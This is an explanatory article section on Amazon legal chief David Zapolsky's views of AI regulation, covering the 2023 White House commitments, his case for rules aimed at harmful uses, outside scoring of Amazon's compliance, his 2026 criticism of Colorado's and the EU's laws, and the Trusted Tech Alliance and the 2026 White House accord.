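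## What has he said and done about AI rules?

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, represented Amazon there. It is not public whether Zapolsky helped negotiate the text, but he spoke for Amazon at the commitments' first anniversary.

### The White House commitments

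The companies made eight promises under three principles. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the principles as safety, security and trust.

| Principle | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Safety | Have people inside and outside the company try to make models misbehave, known as red-teaming; share information about risks with other companies and governments |
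| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders; encourage outsiders to find and report flaws |
| Trust | Help people tell when sound or images are AI-generated; publish what models can do, their limits and their suitable uses; study risks to society, such as bias; use AI on society's greatest challenges |

The promises had no legal force, and the companies said they would keep them until laws on the same issues took effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House set up no way of checking whether the companies kept them.

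The July text applied only to future models more powerful than every model then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Amazon's own Titan. Its promises covered any company that built such a model, regardless of how customers planned to use it. Zapolsky, by contrast, has argued for laws that start from how customers use AI.

### Starting from the harm

In February 2024, Zapolsky said Amazon supported risk-based regulation, meaning rules aimed at specific harmful or high-stakes uses of AI. He was speaking at a summit held by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, as reported in TechTarget's *Amazon weighs in on AI regulation*. He said lawmakers should first name the use that worries them and "the bad thing you're trying to stop", then work backwards to the rules and voluntary practices that would prevent it.

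Suppose legislators fear that software for screening job applicants rejects people because of their race. The use is screening and the harm is discrimination, which is already illegal. Legislators can ask whether existing law covers employers who rely on software and whether rejected applicants could find out what happened, then fill any gaps. A streaming service that uses similar software to recommend films would not have to do anything.

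Zapolsky wanted the most care wherever AI helps make decisions about health, safety or civil rights. He also warned against regulating something that "doesn't really exist yet", because lawmakers might block uses that could save lives.

Some in Congress already agreed with him. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, told the same summit that Congress should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, expected companies to deal with the risks for now because Congress was "dysfunctional", but she still thought regulation was needed.

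Regulating the uses of AI rather than the models has strengths. The agencies that oversee medicine, lending and employment know their fields and can judge an AI tool by its effect on patients, borrowers and applicants. Harmless products avoid the paperwork. This approach also suits Amazon, because the burden falls largely on the hospital or employer that adopts a system. Rules about models apply instead to the companies that build them and perhaps to the cloud services that sell access.

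Rules about permitted uses work less well when the danger lies in a model's general abilities. A model that can explain chemistry, write software and plan experiments will mostly help with homework and office work, but somebody may ask it for help with making a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's network. That person will ignore the rules, and the hospital could be attacked even if it had never used the model. The developer is in the best position to discover the ability before release, limit it, and stop thieves from copying the model, so a law meant to prevent the harm would probably have to cover the developer.

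Zapolsky could answer that a man-made epidemic is the kind of "bad thing" he asks lawmakers to name, and that they can work back from it to a duty to test models. That is a fair reading of his method. But his warning about premature regulation seems to exclude such a rule, because it would apply to the technology itself and before anybody had been hurt. He does not appear to have said which consideration should take priority.

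Amazon had already voluntarily promised to do such testing. In its July 2023 statement, it listed biological and cyber risks among the subjects of red-teaming. It is still unsettled whether the law should require this testing.

### The first anniversary

Zapolsky returned to the commitments in July 2024. On July 11 he spoke at an anniversary event in Washington, where he stressed the value of frameworks that connect industry, government and researchers, according to the event's host, the Washington AI Network (2024). Amazon published his article on the subject on July 22, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI*.

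In the article, on the website of Amazon, he called the public's worries about AI "understandable yet still largely abstract". He thought the past year had shown that rules could protect people without hindering innovation, and that governments now needed to align theirs. He made three requests:

- Every company that builds or uses AI should commit to deploying it responsibly. His example was the invisible watermark that Amazon puts into pictures from its image generator, which can help to limit disinformation.
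- Companies should be open about how they develop and deploy AI. Amazon had published more than ten AI Service Cards, documents that tell AWS customers what a particular AI service is for and where it falls short.
- Companies and governments should share information about safety. He pointed to a consortium set up by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems.

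These measures are useful, but they are weak evidence that the commitments changed what Amazon did. Amazon launched the Service Cards in 2022, the year before it made any promise to the White House. Zapolsky also counted more than 70 "responsible AI" features and more than 500 papers and blog posts, but these totals measure effort and are little evidence of whether a given model is safe. He wrote approvingly of rules, but companies could do everything on his list without a new law.

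The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, responded on August 1 in *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024). It agreed that the world needed common policies on AI and welcomed the watermarks and the cards, but objected that a commitment to responsible deployment could mean almost anything. The group argued that shareholders reward executives for profits and seldom for keeping informal promises. It did not consider Amazon unusually risky and had the same concern about any large company.

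The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to set minimum safety standards, with financial penalties for companies that fell short. Amazon's experts could help write the standards, but independent evaluators would decide whether Amazon had met them, and the government could order it to make a system safer. A Senate committee had just approved two bills to make such evaluations available. The group wanted a further law to require them of all large developers, and it invited Amazon to help improve its draft.

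Its case is strong on enforcement, since nobody would let a drug company be the only judge of its own trials. It is weaker on timing, because evaluators need agreed tests, and in 2024 the consortium that Zapolsky praised was still working on them. A law could have required outside evaluation before the tests were settled, but companies would then have had to prepare for an unknown standard.

Amazon does not appear to have answered the group. The closest thing to an answer is an e-mail that Ellen Schrantz sent for the company in January 2025 to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, which published it. The institute had asked companies what they had done about each numbered commitment. Schrantz replied in general terms that Amazon had red-teamed its most advanced models, worked with other companies on ways to test for chemical, biological, radiological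 and nuclear risks, and built watermarks into its image and video generators. She described how AWS encrypts customers' data but did not mention protecting the weights of Amazon's own models.

Wang and colleagues came closer to the outside evaluation that the Center for AI Policy had in mind. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Amazon satisfied 20 of the 30, for a score of 66.7 percent. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent.

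Amazon earned full marks for helping people identify AI-generated content, the subject of Zapolsky's first example. It did worse on his third request. Wang and colleagues gave every company credit for joining the federal consortium but found no evidence that members shared private information with the government through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had separate agreements with the government's AI safety institute, earned the point for sharing such information. On the security of model weights, Amazon's score amounts to credit for one question out of three.

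The scores support the Center for AI Policy's complaint, because a year and a half after Amazon made its promises, careful outsiders still could not tell from public documents whether it had kept a third of them. The scores don't prove that Amazon broke its promises, since a company could lose points simply by keeping quiet, and secrecy about how it guards its models may be sensible.

### Colorado, Europe and India

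By February 2026 governments had moved from promises to laws, and Zapolsky had become more critical. He spent several days that month at the AI Impact Summit in India, where he spoke on an Information Technology Industry Council panel about AI governance. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Aligning AI Governance Across the Tech Stack ITI C-Suite Panel* (2026) is the fullest record of his views in his own words.

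His view of what counts as high risk had barely changed in two years. He still wanted rules for decisions that affect a person's "life, health, or civil rights", and still wanted lawmakers to check first whether existing laws were enough. He said that an AI shopping assistant and a tool that helps doctors record patients' treatment need different protections, and that a law that treats them alike will keep useful products from people.

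But he now had actual laws to judge, and he disliked them. Colorado had been one of the first American states to pass a comprehensive AI law. He said the law "isn't bad in principle", but that nobody knew how to apply it and that the state had put it on hold. He thought the European Union was in much the same position with its AI Act. Colorado had indeed postponed its law to June 2026, and the European Commission had proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. But delay is imperfect evidence that a law is unworkable, because companies that expect to bear its costs also press for more time.

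Both laws are also largely risk-based. Colorado's covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, and the AI Act attaches many of its duties to a list of high-risk uses. Zapolsky had said these kinds of decisions deserved the most care, but he complained that legislators had drawn up "theoretical constructs of high risk, low risk" before anyone knew what the categories meant in practice. He may be right about particular clauses, but a legislator who accepted both his principle and his objection could do little except wait until the categories were better understood.

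His wording had narrowed too. In 2024 he spoke of preventing harms that people were "concerned might happen", while in India he proposed to work back "from the harms we can see today". Read literally, the later wording means that lawmakers would act after people had already been harmed. That may be tolerable for a faulty loan decision, which a court can correct, but much less so for an epidemic. The change may only be his choice of words on a panel. He also told the audience that governments "can't rule out regulation completely" and that Amazon favors rules requiring companies to develop and deploy AI responsibly.

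Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, has sounded less open to regulation than Zapolsky. In June 2025 he said regulation of any kind "tends to retard progress" and that the industry should work out the right standards, guided by its customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025). Zapolsky also prefers standards but has consistently been open to binding law.

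He also said that Amazon likes to launch a product everywhere at once, but that its teams sometimes cannot tell how a country's rules would apply, so they launch elsewhere first and wait. He named no product, so it is hard to judge how much customers lose. He conceded that when technology companies hold something back from Europe, they typically work the problem out.

Another panelist, Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, said Europe's early regulation had given his company an edge, because it learned to handle such rules and could then help customers with them in places like Colorado. DeepL's business is much narrower than Amazon's, so its compliance costs may be lower. Still, if a smaller company can treat compliance as an advantage, the burden is probably lighter than Zapolsky suggested.

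He offered Peru, Japan and India as better examples, saying they had proceeded cautiously. Peru is a surprising choice, since it passed a national AI law in 2023, a year before the European Union adopted its own. India was his host, and Amazon plans to invest $35 billion there by 2030. In an interview that week, he told Srivastav that regulation worldwide was moving from one-size-fits-all approaches to more specialized ones, and that India reflected the trend. Asked about Amazon's clashes with the Indian government, he said the company's responsibility was to comply with the law wherever it operates. CEOInterviews' *David Zapolsky on investment*, a weak source because it is machine-compiled, quotes him praising India's "principles-based" approach over detailed rules like those in Europe's privacy law.

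### Who controls the model

Zapolsky told the panel that Amazon gives its customers control over AI. Through Bedrock, an AWS service, businesses can choose from more than 100 models made by Amazon and others. They can filter what a model produces, and neither its developer nor Amazon receives the data they feed it. AWS also tells them what a service is suitable for. He said Amazon tests its own models for problems and corrects bias before customers get the models.

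This arrangement fits his view of regulation, because the customer who chooses the use can also adjust the safeguards. But a hospital that buys access to a model may be unable to find a flaw that arose in training. If the law regulates only the hospital's use, the hospital is held responsible for a defect that only the developer could have found. His remark about testing suggests he accepts that developers also have duties, though he did not say which should be legally required.

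Asked what he hoped for in the coming year, he said, as he had in 2024, that countries should converge on an emerging consensus. He suggested building on ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. AWS was already certified, and Schrantz had told the Brennan Center that it was the first major cloud provider to announce this. Wider use of the standard would therefore cost Amazon less than it would cost most companies. But the certificate covers an organization's procedures, which can be sound even when a particular model is dangerous.

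Six days before the panel, AWS had made a new set of voluntary promises by joining the Trusted Tech Alliance, launched at the Munich Security Conference. The Trusted Tech Alliance (2026) announced 15 founding companies from ten countries, including Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Nokia and SAP. Cyber Daily's *Matter of trust* (2026) counted 16 two days later, adding the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The members agreed to five principles covering corporate governance, secure development, suppliers, open digital systems, and respect for law and data protection.

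Zapolsky gave Amazon's statement, which said that cooperation among "like-minded industry peers" was essential to customers' trust. The alliance responds to a commercial concern, since many governments have become wary of depending on foreign technology, and its members want buyers to judge a supplier by its conduct rather than its nationality. One of its principles includes "independent assessment", which the Center for AI Policy asked for in 2024. However, the launch announcement did not name an assessor or specify a penalty for a member that fails.

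### The accord Amazon did not sign

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each agreed to strengthen its internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the results. The steps are voluntary, but the accord says it "may make sense to codify" them in law over time.

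Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Trump AI accord. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, both attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had sent round a draft beforehand, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had gathered support among the guests.

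Amazon's reasons are not public. Bezos no longer runs the company and may not have been there to speak for it, but that would not explain Microsoft's absence. Both companies build their own models and sell access to other developers' models, so they may have thought the accord suited them badly. Or they may have objected to the audits or wanted more time. Nothing published appears to connect Zapolsky with the accord or the decision to stay out, although a company would normally consult its head of law and policy about such a document.

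In its written terms, the accord resembles initiatives he has supported. It is voluntary, like the 2023 commitments, and calls for outside assessment, like the Trusted Tech Alliance. But it concerns how a company controls its AI as a whole, rather than any particular use, and raises the possibility of making those controls law.
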